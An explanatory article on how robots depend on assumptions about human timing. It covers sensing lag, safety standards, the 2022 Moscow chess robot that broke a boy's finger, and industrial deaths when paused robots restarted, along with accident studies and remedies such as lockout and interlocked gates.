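# Unexpected human timing and behaviour as a cause of robot accidents

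## How robots come to depend on human timing

An interactive robot moves under its own control in a space where people also move or act. Examples include unfenced factory arms, delivery robots, driverless cars, humanoids that perform for crowds and arms that play board games. For decades most industrial robots ran behind fences, and what people did outside the fence had little effect on the robot. Without a fence, safety depends partly on what people nearby do and when they do it.

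A timing assumption is anything in a robot's design or training that works only if people move at a certain speed, act in a certain order or wait a certain length of time. Most of these assumptions do no harm, because most people behave as the designer expected. They cause problems when someone does something ordinary that the designer did not plan for.

The best-regulated interactive robots are collaborative robots, industrial arms meant to share an unfenced workspace with people. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, 10% of industry respondents in a 2024 European survey reported having them in their workplace. In most cases, the person and the robot do separate jobs, either side by side or one after the other. The current international standard for industrial robot installations, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not use the term "collaborative robot"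 because engineers can verify only a whole application, including its task and surrounding equipment, as collaborative, since the same arm may be safe in one layout and dangerous in another.

### Sensing, deciding and moving

A robot that responds to people runs a loop. Sensors take a reading, a computer uses it to work out where things are and what the robot should do, motors carry out the command, and the loop begins again. Each step takes time, so when the arm moves, the person is no longer quite where the camera recorded them.

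*OmniRobotHome* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this lag step by step in a furnished test home with 48 cameras and three robot arms. Images reached the computers' memory 45 milliseconds (ms) after the cameras took them. Finding the person's joints in each view took another 20 ms, waiting for the slower cameras took 44 ms, and combining the views into one three-dimensional figure took 21 ms. Forecasting the person's next movements added 34 ms, and checking whether the arm should retreat added 33 ms. The decision to retreat came 198 ms after the cameras took the images. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 28 cm in that time, before the arm starts to move.

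Other robots have similar lags. The robot in *Physical Atari* (2026), which watches a screen and works a joystick, took about 165 ms from image to movement, not counting the time a neural network would need to choose the action. That is roughly a human reaction time. The humanoid in *Social Humanoid* (2026), which responds to the movements of people around it, had a median lag of 308 ms, long enough for a person walking to cover 43 cm. Faster computing shortens only part of the lag. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured a robot that took 33 ms to read out the camera image and another 15 ms to go from command to motion, however fast the program in between ran.

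Software can correct for the robot's own movement during the lag. The method in *VLASH* (2025) uses the movements already ordered to calculate where the arm will be when new commands take effect. The computer has no such record of what the person will do next, so the designer has to guess, for example that the person will stay put or keep walking at the same pace.

A delay has almost no effect while the robot's surroundings stand still, so it is easy to overlook in testing. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added artificial delays to simulated robot arms. When the arm had to set a bowl on a plate that barely moved, a 200 ms delay changed the success rate by a few percentage points. When the plate moved at 10 cm per second, a delay of only 100 ms cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. A plate is a poor model of a person, but a walking person moves about fourteen times as fast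 as that plate.

Shortening the lag does not solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of four people against a moving arm and counted how often the arm got into the person's path. An arm that reacted only when the person came within half a metre got in the way in 26% of cases, and adding a second of delay raised that to only 32%. An arm that retreated based on a 1.5-second forecast of the person's movement got in the way in 7% of cases, even with a narrower safety margin. Because the movements were recorded, the people could not step aside or slow down as they might in real life. The forecast also assumes that people will move like those in its training data, which covered four hours of ten people moving about that one room.

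### Where the assumption sits

Timing assumptions are easiest to see in a fixed program, which is a list of movements that an engineer writes in advance. The robot pauses between two movements so that a person can do their part. For example, the arm delivers a component, waits while a worker fits it, and then continues. The pause may end after a set number of seconds, when a sensor registers the component in its holder, or when the worker steps out of a marked area. In each case, the engineer has assumed that the worker will have finished and have both hands clear by then, which the machine does not measure.

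One common arrangement, monitored standstill, works this way by design. As EU-OSHA describes it, the robot halts with its power still on when a person enters the workspace, and it may continue as soon as the person leaves. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, generally permits a restart only when someone deliberately operates a control, but machines in automatic mode may restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. If the operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty and the controls do not block a start while someone is inside, the regulation requires a warning signal and then enough time for people to get out. Whoever sets that time has to assume how fast people move.

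Safety calculations are the second place where robots come to depend on human timing. They determine when a robot makes a protective stop, which a safety function triggers automatically when a person is too close or the robot passes a limit. (A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button.) Most robot arms that keep moving by themselves while people are near use one of two safety methods.

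Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Engineers calculate the protective separation distance, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop in time, from the speeds of the person and robot, the robot's response and braking times, and the error of the sensors. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. This method depends less on when a person arrives, but the protective stop usually cannot trigger until there is contact, so EU-OSHA asks that the robot's movements be logical and predictable to the worker.

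Such a calculation often uses a single number for human speed. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), the engineers took 1.6 metres per second as a worker's average speed. A person moving that fast needs about 469 ms to cross the 750 mm zone in which the robot must change its speed, and the engineers judged the robot's measured reaction times short enough. Someone running at 2.5 metres per second would cross the zone in 300 ms. Standards bodies choose the number according to whom they have in mind. ISO's robot standard is written for working adults. It covers workplaces that keep the public out and excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access.

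The third place, a learned policy, is harder to inspect. This is a program, trained from examples or by trial and error, that turns sensor readings into robot actions. A vision-language-action model is a large learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. The model makes the decisions in the loop. It receives the latest sensor readings and produces a short run of movements, which the robot carries out before the next decision (*SR-VLA*, 2026). If the model needs several control steps to compute its answer, every movement rests on an observation at least that many steps old. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) takes this delay as the starting point for its correction method.

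A learned policy tends to reproduce whatever regularities its training examples contain, so it can depend on a human speed or waiting time that nobody wrote into it. Wen and colleagues found a clear case of this with objects. The models they tested had learned from demonstrations in which only the robot moved, and they drove the arm at a nearly constant speed however fast the target was travelling. None of the demonstrations had required the robot to hurry. Recordings of people can have the same effect. If everyone in them holds out a hand and keeps it still until the robot lets go, the policy has no example of what to do when someone pulls their hand back. An engineer can look up and change the pause in a fixed program or the speed in a safety calculation, but the usual way to find such an assumption in a learned policy is to test the robot with people who behave differently from those in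 the recordings.

### Five ways a person can depart from the assumption

Erik Hollnagel, a researcher on human error, sorted mistaken actions by their outward form into eight simple types, including acting early or late, reversing the order of steps, repeating a step and leaving one out. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) applies this scheme to robot safety analysis, on the grounds that a realistic model of a worker has to reproduce errors too. Timing assumptions can be analysed with a shorter list, plus movement speed, which is not among Hollnagel's eight types.

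| Departure | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Too early | A customer at a coffee kiosk reaches for the cup while the robot arm is still setting it down. |
| Too late | A man taking a bottle from a household robot turns towards a ringing phone, and the gripper opens before his fingers close. |
| Out of order | A packer puts the lid on a box before the robot has put the goods in, and is still pressing it down when the arm descends. |
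| At an unusual speed | A child runs across a hotel lobby towards a delivery robot whose settings suit adults at a walk. |
| Back in the space after leaving | A machinist steps out of the robot's area, remembers a spanner on the table and steps back in as the robot restarts. |

People are early or late relative to the robot's plan. The customer at the kiosk would have been on time if the arm had been quicker. People can also be unusually slow, as when someone with a walking frame is still in a doorway that should be clear according to the robot's planned route. If a person skips a step, the sensor readings are the same as if the step were late, at least until the program times out or continues without it.

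Several people in the table made no mistake by any normal standard, and manufacturers' duties under safety law do not depend on one. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard on machine risk, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a worker who has learned the rhythm of a screw-driving robot might reach in to swap the empty tray during a step that usually lasts ten seconds. The instructions forbid this, but it saves time, and a designer could have foreseen it. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design for such misuse as well as for the intended use, and to avoid letting the machine set the work rate. The work rate affects timing because a worker who is struggling to keep up with a robot has a constant reason to reach in early.

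### Faults, missed people and mixed causes

A timing failure is different from a breakdown. ISO's general machine standard defines reliability as a machine's ability to perform its required function under specified conditions, for a given period, without failing. A robot can be reliable in this sense and still close its gripper on a person's hand, if the specified conditions assumed that the hand had already been withdrawn. The Machinery Regulation also treats these causes separately. One requirement is that faults in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and another is that reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to one.

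One way to classify an accident is to ask whether it would still have happened if the person had behaved as the design assumed. If a cable snaps and the arm drops, the injury would still happen, so the cause is a mechanical fault. If the machine worked as designed and only the person's timing differed from what the design assumed, the cause is a timing assumption. Failure to detect the person is a separate case, because a robot can't adjust to someone missing from its data, however that person behaves.

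Investigators seldom find only one of these causes in an accident. A designer who assumes that people will keep their hands away during the robot's turn often sees little reason to pay for a sensor to check. The accident report may then name either the assumption or the lack of detection as the cause, depending on which it emphasises. Detection also takes time, so a scanner may meet its specification and still register a running person too late for the arm to stop.

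Breakdowns change what people do. When a jammed part halts the robot, a worker goes in to free it, and freeing it triggers the signal the program needs to continue. EU-OSHA lists restarts after someone has come too close, and the switch to autonomous running as an operator enters or leaves, among the characteristics to examine before people share a space with a robot. Wear can create a similar danger without a halt. If the brakes take longer to stop the arm than they did when engineers calculated the separation distance, a person walking at the expected speed can reach the arm while it is still moving.

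## The chess robot that broke a boy's finger in Moscow, 2022

On 19 July 2022, a robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger while playing chess against him and two other children at the Moscow Chess Open. The boy placed a piece on the board before the robot had finished its own move, and the arm kept moving while his hand was in the way. The press reports mention no broken part or software crash.

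Konstantin Kosteniuk, a Russian chess coach and inventor, designed the robot. It had played in public since at least 2010, usually under the name Chess Terminator. The Moscow Chess Federation rented it for the tournament.

### What the video shows

Baza, a Russian news channel on Telegram, posted a video of the accident two days later. Reporters who watched it agree that the arm lifts one of the boy's pieces off the board and the boy quickly puts another of his pieces on the same square. The arm then comes down and traps his finger, and adults rush over to free him.

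In chess, a capturing piece moves onto the square of the piece it takes, and the opponent can often recapture there. A person usually captures in one quick motion. The robot needed two trips, one to remove the boy's piece and one to bring its own, and the square was empty between them. McGourty writes in *Chess robot breaks boy's finger* that the boy recaptured on this square, d1, forgetting that the robot had yet to place its piece.

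The reports disagree about what the gripper was doing when it came down. If McGourty is right, it was bringing the robot's own piece to d1. According to The Washington Times (2022), it was reaching for the piece the boy had just put down. Sergey Smagin, a vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said it was apparently trying to pick up another piece, according to Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy's Finger*. Baza wrote that the robot squeezed the finger hard, whereas Mogg, in *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger during game*, wrote that the arm pinned it to the board. Whether the finger was squeezed or pinned affects which remedies would have worked, because squeezing force comes from the gripper and pressing force from the arm's motors.

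The boy could not free himself. Mein-MMO's *Chess robot breaks 7-year-old boy's finger* describes operators fumbling with a control pad to no effect while other men tried to release him. The Washington Times reports that the struggle lasted about 15 seconds, but Bolding, in *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger*, writes that the men freed him within a few seconds.

Sources disagree even on whether the boy's finger was broken. ChessTech's *Robot squeezes finger* (2022), a news item of a few lines, calls the reports of a broken finger false but gives no evidence. Sergey Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the robot broke the finger, although he had reason to play the injury down. The boy finished the tournament in a cast while volunteers wrote down his moves. A fracture is more likely, though no medical record is public.

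### What the officials said

Both officials blamed the boy's haste but conceded that the machine might need changes. Lazarev told the Russian news agency TASS that players have to give the robot time to respond and that the boy hurried. *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) quotes the same statement, in which he said that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws" and would have to think about stronger protection. He added that the federation had nothing to do with the robot.

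Smagin called the robot "absolutely safe" and said, "There are certain safety rules and the child, apparently, violated them." But The Washington Post's *Chess-playing robot breaks finger of 7-year-old boy during match* (2022) also quotes him as saying that children apparently needed an additional warning and that the robot might need an additional protection system. In the translation in The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022), he guessed that the boy broke the rules in "time trouble", or when short of time on the clock, which would have given him a reason to hurry. Other translations leave out the mention of time trouble.

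In these statements, neither man explained how a child was supposed to know that the robot had finished its move.

No technical investigation of the accident is public, nor is any finding by a prosecutor, although Lazarev said the boy's parents wanted to contact the prosecutor's office. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry titled *Chess-Playing Robot Broke Child's Finger in Russia*. The entry is based on five news reports and dates the accident to 21 July, the day the video appeared. Software labelled the case "lack of capability or robustness".

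### The robot's turn as a sequence of states

The robot's program is not public, so the sequence below is a reconstruction from descriptions of two similar machines. New Atlas' *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in blitz match* describes Kosteniuk's robot as it was in 2010. It had no camera, detected moves through sensors in the pieces and pressed the chess clock to end its turn. *Gambit* (Matuszek, Mayton and colleagues, 2011) describes a chess robot from the University of Washington and Intel. Its arm captures by first removing the opponent's piece and then moving its own. To pick up a piece, the arm moves above the square, lowers the gripper to a height that suits the piece and closes it.

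The 2022 machine may have differed from the 2010 one. New Atlas describes a three-pronged gripper on the 2010 machine, while *How to conduct a robot risk assessment*, an article in the trade magazine Assembly, describes the robot in the accident as having two fingers.

| State | What the robot does | What starts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wait | Keeps still while the player moves | The sensors register a legal move |
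| 2. Choose | Computes a reply, in this case a capture on d1 | The chess program returns a move |
| 3. Clear | Lifts the player's piece off d1 and drops it beside the board | The gripper has let go of the piece |
| 4. Fetch | Lowers the open gripper over its own piece and closes it | The gripper has closed |
| 5. Place | Carries the piece to d1, lowers it and opens the gripper | The gripper has opened |
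| 6. End the turn | Presses the clock | The robot returns to state 1 |

In this reconstruction, the program responds to the player only in state 1. From state 3 onwards, the robot's previous movement triggers each step. The timing assumes that no hand comes over the board until the robot has pressed the clock.

An early move becomes dangerous in state 3, as soon as the captured piece has left d1. By then a good player can often see which capture the robot is making and how to answer it, but the gripper still has to come down twice more. Because the robot serves three boards, a player may also be unable to tell whether an arm swinging away has finished at that board or is about to return.

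McGourty's account puts the accident in state 5, with the arm lowering its piece onto a square the boy had just filled. Smagin's remark fits state 4 if the robot's own piece stood close to the boy's hand. The Washington Times version is harder to fit, because there is no reason for the arm to return to d1 for a piece when it has just cleared that square. That could happen if the sensors registered the boy's early move as a complete turn and the robot had already begun its next capture.

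Under the first two readings, the arm would not have touched the boy's hand if he had waited for the turn to end, so the cause was the assumption that players would wait. The third reading involves a different timing assumption, that a player's hand is clear as soon as the piece is down. In all three, the robot apparently could not detect a hand.

### Four remedies tested against the sequence

The simplest remedy is to check that d1 is empty in state 5, as it should be. If the 2022 robot still used sensors in the pieces, they could have registered the boy's piece when he put it down, and the program could have halted the arm. Gambit makes such checks before and after each move, and it pauses the game and asks for help when something is wrong. Frequent pauses would be a nuisance at a show. In six test games, Gambit asked for help in 38 of 786 manipulations, about six times a game, often because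 it had fumbled a piece.

The check would have to come before the arm lowers, because in state 5 the gripper is already closed around a piece. It would also miss a child's hand holding a piece just above d1, since sensors that track pieces do not register fingers and the square still counts as empty. The check does not help in state 4, when the square is supposed to be occupied. Ryan Calo, a professor at the University of Washington, said in Michigan Public's *Are robots masters of strategy, and also grudges?* (2022) that the programmers should have made the robot able to tell a boy's thumb from a pawn or a rook. Making that distinction requires a camera or a more sensitive gripper.

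Limiting grip force works without any information about the player. A chess piece is light, so the gripper needs only enough force to keep it from slipping. Gambit's fingertips are rubber stretched over a hollow frame, so they bend around whatever they hold. If the boy's finger was caught in state 4, a weak, soft gripper would probably have pinched it without breaking it. If the arm was pressing his finger onto the board in state 5, a weaker grip would have made little difference. In that case, the limit would also have to cover the arm's downward push, as power and force limiting does.

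A gentler arm usually has to move more slowly, which is a handicap in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes per game. In 2012 Kosteniuk's robot won a blitz match against an arm made by the German company KUKA. Mukhamedov (2012) reports in *Chesska defends World Champion title for Robot Chess* that the KUKA arm could not keep to its five minutes in the longer games.

A gripper that opens on resistance acts only after contact, so it would have shortened the time the boy's finger was trapped but not prevented the accident. Every chess piece resists the gripper, so the program has to compare the resistance with what a piece of that size should produce. If the two don't match, the gripper should open and the arm should lift. In state 5, an arm that only opened its gripper would keep pressing, and an ordinary protective stop could freeze the arm with the finger still under it. The operators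 failed to free the boy using the control pad, which suggests that the robot had no quick release or that they did not know how to use it. Whether a release would have prevented the fracture depends on how fast the force built up, and nobody has published a measurement.

A sensor over the board can detect a hand before the arm touches it. The arm would then stay back until the hand had gone, instead of moving on the assumption that the board was empty. Gambit, the robot built by Matuszek and colleagues, has a depth camera that can detect hands. They used it to pause reading the board while a hand was present, but do not describe using it to stop the arm. Gambit also leans back to get a clear view of the board, and the arm may block that view during a move, when the danger is greatest.

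*HARMONIOUS* (2023) combined vision with proximity and touch sensing on a humanoid robot. The robot played a children's game called Bubbles against a person. The first player to put a hand over the right card wins the round, so both reach for the same place at once. The human player often cheated by pushing the robot away or covering parts of the table with his hands, and the robot coped without endangering him. The demonstration covered one game and gives no failure rate.

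An overhead sensor can also detect a hand with no piece in it. When the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik played Kosteniuk's robot in 2010, he held out his hand to offer a draw during a pause in its play. The robot played on, and Kramnik had to pull his hand away quickly. A check of the squares would have found nothing wrong. But a sensor helps only if the arm can stop in the time a child takes to move a hand across the board, so the robot still needs a force limit for when the sensor detects a hand too late.

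### Was the child at fault?

The officials had a point, because players were supposed to wait and the boy was experienced. Baza reported that he was one of Moscow's 30 strongest players under the age of nine. Smagin said the robot had played for about 15 years without a similar accident. But the players' reflexes may have helped prevent one. Kramnik got his hand away in time. Mukhamedov reports that the grandmaster Alexander Grischuk, who played the KUKA arm in 2012, jerked back every time it made a move close to him. A seven-year-old absorbed in a game is less likely to be watching the arm.

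Safety law covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The European Commission's draft Machinery Regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), defines such misuse to include use "in a way not intended in the instructions for use". So even if the boy ignored a rule to wait, it still matters whether a designer could have predicted that.

A designer could have anticipated that a child would move too soon. An immediate recapture is among the most common replies in chess, and children are often impatient. Twelve years earlier, Kramnik had shown in public that even an adult professional could misread a pause in the robot's play. Smagin's remark about warning children suggests that he expected others to make the same mistake.

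European law did not apply in Moscow, so its definition is only a point of comparison here. That law also requires manufacturers to account for misuse in their designs, but it was the organisers who chose to seat young children at the board, and they could have warned the children or kept an adult beside each one.

Manufacturers may have more defences under the law elsewhere. Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old's finger* considers the case under Australian consumer law, which would ordinarily make the manufacturer liable. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time of supply, or that the player used the robot in an unintended way. Kramnik's near miss weakens the first defence for any robot of this type supplied after 2010. Officials made the second argument about the boy, and it fails wherever the law requires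 designers to allow for predictable misuse.

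## Factory workers who entered while the robot was paused

Industrial robots often pause mid-cycle to wait for a part, for another machine to finish or for a timer to run out. A paused robot can look as if it is switched off. In a recurring kind of factory accident, a worker mistakes the pause for a shutdown and goes in, and the cycle resumes while the worker is within the robot's reach.

The engineer who programs such a cycle assumes that nobody will be near the arm when it is ready to continue. This is usually true behind a fence while production runs smoothly. But when a part jams or a sensor fails, someone has to go in, and the same fault has often stopped the arm.

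### Five kinds of halt

In 1983, the Japanese researchers Sugimoto and Kawaguchi analysed 18 near accidents with industrial robots. They pointed out that robots halt for so many reasons that operators struggle to tell the halts apart. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) reproduces their list of five kinds of halt. The right-hand column below adds what typically ends each kind.

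| Halt | Cause | What sets the robot moving again |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Someone presses the emergency control | Someone resets the control and starts the robot |
| Temporary | Someone presses pause | Someone ends the pause, perhaps from a panel with no view of the arm |
| Malfunction | Part of the machine fails | Someone clears the fault, which in a badly designed system is enough by itself |
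| Condition | The program requires a part, a signal or a certain time before the next step | The part, signal or time arrives |
| End of work | The program has finished | A new batch or a start command arrives |

A condition halt, in which the program waits for a signal, is the most deceptive kind of pause because it can end without anyone pressing anything. A worker can even end it by accident, for example when freeing a jammed part triggers the signal.

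Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, a car parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama, may have died in a similar way. On 18 June 2016 the assembly line stopped, and she and three colleagues went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault. According to the U.S. Department of Labor (2016), the robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. The Justice Department, quoted in the Star-Telegram, described the station as an enclosure containing several robots and other machines. If only the sensor fault was holding up the cycle, clearing it would have restarted the robot.

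A person can also restart the robot. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes four robot deaths in Japan, two of which happened this way. One man stepped between a robot and an industrial planer and reactivated the robot before he was completely out of its way. In the other case, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach.

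### The Michigan die-casting death, 1984

Sanderson and colleagues at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, compared the Japanese deaths with one in Michigan. A NIOSH team had investigated the Michigan death on site a month after it happened. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report by the CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, calls this death the first documented robot death in the United States, although a robot arm had killed a worker at a car plant in 1979.

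The company made die castings, which are metal parts formed in a mould under pressure. It had about 280 employees and 24 die-casting machines, two of them automated with robots. The factory ran around the clock, and employees had recently been working six and sometimes seven days a week. The man who died was 34 and had 15 years' experience in die casting. Three weeks earlier he had finished a one-week course in which the robot's manufacturer taught operators to stay out of the robot's reach while it was running.

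According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot took a casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and put it into a press that trimmed the edges. The cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. A safety rail ran along two sides of the working area, with a gate wired to the robot's controls. But there were gaps of 81 cm between the gate and the die-casting machine and 48 cm at the far end of the rail.

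At about 1 pm on Saturday 21 July, the operator climbed over or through the rail, or walked through one of the gaps. His reason is uncertain. He had an air gun with him, so colleagues thought he might have been blowing scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole 10 cm thick, which the company had installed to block the arm if it went out of control.

The robot stalled against his body but kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed its programmed movement. A man at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. As in Moscow, the rescuers struggled with a hand-held controller. They gave up on the first one and used another, fetched from a second robot, to move the arm off him. He died in hospital five days later of brain damage following cardiac arrest. The examiners found no sign of crushing injuries.

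NIOSH describes the robot as running when he went in, so this is not a clear case of a worker trusting a pause. He might have entered during a short wait between two steps, but nobody saw him enter. In the alert it issued afterwards, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), NIOSH says he apparently thought the area behind the arm was safe. Sanderson and colleagues add that the managers had not recognised the danger there either.

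Still, NIOSH wanted training courses to stress this warning: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped."

### What the accident studies count

NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* reports 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Injuries are more frequent, and several teams have sorted accident reports to find the usual causes.

The highest figure for restarts comes from *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025), which covers 303 accident reports. It uses network analysis to map which robot characteristics, errors and workplace conditions occur together, and identifies seven types of accident from the clusters. Unexpected activation accounted for more than 60% of the accidents and remained the most common type as robot technology advanced. Sensor and signal communication errors became more frequent in the later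 reports.

The 60% figure probably overestimates how common the pause-and-resume pattern is. "Unexpected activation" can include starts that happened because the robot's wait ended, a colleague pressed a button or a circuit failed. Only the first two causes depend on what people did and when.

*Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence of this pattern. The researchers read 262 accident reports line by line and recorded every human error and every robot error, including missing safety functions. The most common pairing was a worker who had not properly locked out the power and a robot that could not detect people and stop for them. Often the worker had also misjudged the robot's state, especially when it looked inactive beforehand. The paper gives no percentage for this combination. It is also weak independent confirmation, because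 200 of the 262 cases came from an earlier Korean study, and the 303-report analysis, which came from some of the same universities, probably reuses many of the same cases.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) traces each of 369 accidents reported in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 to a direct cause and then to root causes. It attributes 237 accidents to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions. The largest group under unsafe behaviour, with 148 accidents, was entry to dangerous places or parts. In another 13, someone else operated the robot at the wrong moment or without need, which the study calls "random operation by others".

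Those 13 cases, under 4% of the total, are most clearly tied to the order in which people acted. Adding every entry to a dangerous place would raise the share to 44%, but some of those workers may have reached into a robot that was plainly moving. The true share could be anywhere between the two, or higher if some of the unsafe conditions involved restarts.

In the Korean data, 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The remaining 46% happened during operation, but typically when something unusual was going on. For example, a worker was removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, or the robot suddenly started while someone was dealing with an emergency.

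*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 US robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, taken from the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. Of these, 54 involved robots fixed in place and caused 66 injuries, mostly severed fingers and broken bones in the head or trunk. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken bones in the legs and feet. Amputations are so prominent partly because employers have to report every one, but have to report a broken finger only if the worker is admitted to hospital.

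The researchers sorted the written accounts by task, triggering event and contributing factors. Their main results don't include the share of accidents attributed to timing. They recommend collision avoidance that detects individual hands and feet, because a system that looks for a whole person can miss a hand reaching in.

These studies don't show how many accidents involved collaborative robots. Neither the Korean study nor Guo and colleagues counted them separately, and the main US figures are split only by whether the robot was stationary or mobile. Most of the evidence is therefore about industrial robots in general, many of them large arms that were not designed to share a space with people.

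Timing failures are hard to identify mainly because accident reports lack detail. The US researchers call for more structured and detailed reports, and Guo and colleagues found too little detail to explain why workers made errors, and nothing about failures by supervisors and managers. An investigator would need to know how long the robot had been still, why the worker thought it had stopped and what restarted it, but a description such as "the arm moved unexpectedly" includes none of this.

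### How long a pause has to last to seem safe

In the 1980s the Japanese ergonomist Nagamachi had a robot drop a part beneath its arm and then pause for zero to four seconds. University students estimated how dangerous it would be to pick up the part during the pause. According to Helander and Karwan, the students judged pauses of three and four seconds completely safe, whether the arm had been moving at 14 or 46 cm per second.

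Nagamachi thought the students were wrong, and that in a real factory even the longer pauses would have been unsafe unless someone had switched the robot off. Helander and Karwan were less sure what the answers meant, because the setting had probably encouraged the students to call the pauses safe and working operators might have judged differently. They suggested unobtrusively observing operators at work.

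Another of Nagamachi's experiments gives a clearer sign of overconfidence. The students stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. At 14 cm per second, half of them came within 1.3 cm, and at 46 cm per second, within 19.5 cm. The arm would cover those distances in about 0.09 and 0.42 seconds. In a separate Japanese experiment, eleven people held down a button to move a robot, and took 0.53 seconds on average to let go when it unexpectedly came towards them. Even with a finger already on the button, they would have been too slow at either distance.

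In an experiment published in 1990, Rahimi and Karwowski used real robots in an industrial setting to study how long a robot must stand idle before people perceive it as safe. In *Perception of safe robot idle time in virtual reality*, Or, Duffy and Cheung (2009) compared those results with the judgements of 32 people who watched simulated robots. The robot's size and speed both significantly affected the idle time that people considered safe. In *Impact of dynamic virtual and real robots on perceived safe waiting time*, Ng, Duffy and Yucel (2011) also followed Karwowski and Rahimi's designs, and found that people judged waiting times similarly in virtual and real workplaces.

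A robot's size and speed give a reasonable idea of how badly it could hurt someone, but they are a poor guide to whether it is about to move. That depends on its program, and a small, slow arm can restart as suddenly as a large one. A worker who has seen a hundred four-second pauses may know the usual rhythm, but that won't help them predict when the robot will restart if a missing part extends the pause to a minute.

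The evidence is limited. Beauchamp and Stobbe's *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* found only 11 studies of how people perform around robots. In addition, the experiments on pauses recorded what people judged safe, which may differ from what they do when a supervisor is waiting for the line to restart.

### Lockout, gates and deliberate restart

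Lockout makes such judgements unnecessary. Before anyone goes in, a worker cuts the power, releases stored energy such as hydraulic pressure, and padlocks the switch in the off position. Everyone who enters adds a lock and keeps the key, so nobody can start the robot until the last person has come out. A tag on each lock names its owner, which is why American rules call the procedure lockout/tagout. The procedure applies to short jobs as well as major repairs. In the Ajin case, prosecutors said that clearing a sensor fault counts as servicing and that employers must de-energise the machinery first, according to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023).

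An interlocked gate is quicker to use. Opening it triggers a switch that stops the robot. In its 1984 alert, NIOSH recommended these gates, with a backup such as a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) or a floor sensor to stop the robot if someone crosses the barrier another way. The Michigan robot had an interlocked gate but no working backup, so the robot did not shut off when a man went around the gate.

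The gate switch also detects only whether the gate is closed. If a colleague closes it behind someone, the controls receive the same signal as if the cell were empty. A light curtain at the entrance has a similar weakness, because a person who has walked through no longer interrupts the beams. Closing the gate should therefore allow a restart but not trigger one. Someone must then press a separate button outside the cell, where they can see all of it. The European restart rules described earlier generally work this way.

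Even when a restart is deliberate, safety depends on someone checking the cell properly. In the Japanese welding accident, one worker deliberately started the robot without realising that the other was inside. Lockout would have prevented this, because the man inside would have been carrying the key. Sensors that continuously cover the whole cell, as in speed and separation monitoring, can also prevent this kind of accident.

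Some jobs can't be done with the power off. For example, an engineer looking for a fault may need to see the movement that goes wrong. When the normal guards are removed, the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011) allows movement only at the scheduled speed, only while someone is commanding it, and only if no part of anyone's body is in the danger zone. NIOSH's alert recommends a second worker who can switch the robot off, and instruments that let people diagnose faults from outside.

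Factories were slow to install even basic barriers. *Survey of robot safety in industry* (1993) reports questionnaire answers from 19 US companies with more than 580 robots in total. Only 20% of the robots were completely enclosed, and 60% had a limited barrier or none. The 36 companies that did not reply may have been less careful than those that did.

### Rule-breaking or a task that forces entry

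Workers know many of these rules but still enter without following them. NIOSH's investigators concluded that the major factor in the Michigan death may have been the victim's own behaviour. Colleagues had previously seen him in the working area while the robot was running, and had warned him. According to the CDC report, another employee usually did the cleaning with the robot on hold, so there was a safer way to do the job. The investigators recommended disciplinary action against anyone who entered without first stopping the robot.

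Sanderson and colleagues also suspected that experience had made the worker careless. He was among the most skilled operators of the robot and had nicknamed it "Robby". They thought that workers who see a robot as a teammate might concentrate on the teamwork and forget about safety. They mention that some European countries were using fewer guards at the time, so that workers would not feel falsely secure and would learn self-discipline. The Michigan company instead replaced the rail with a fence that closed the gaps.

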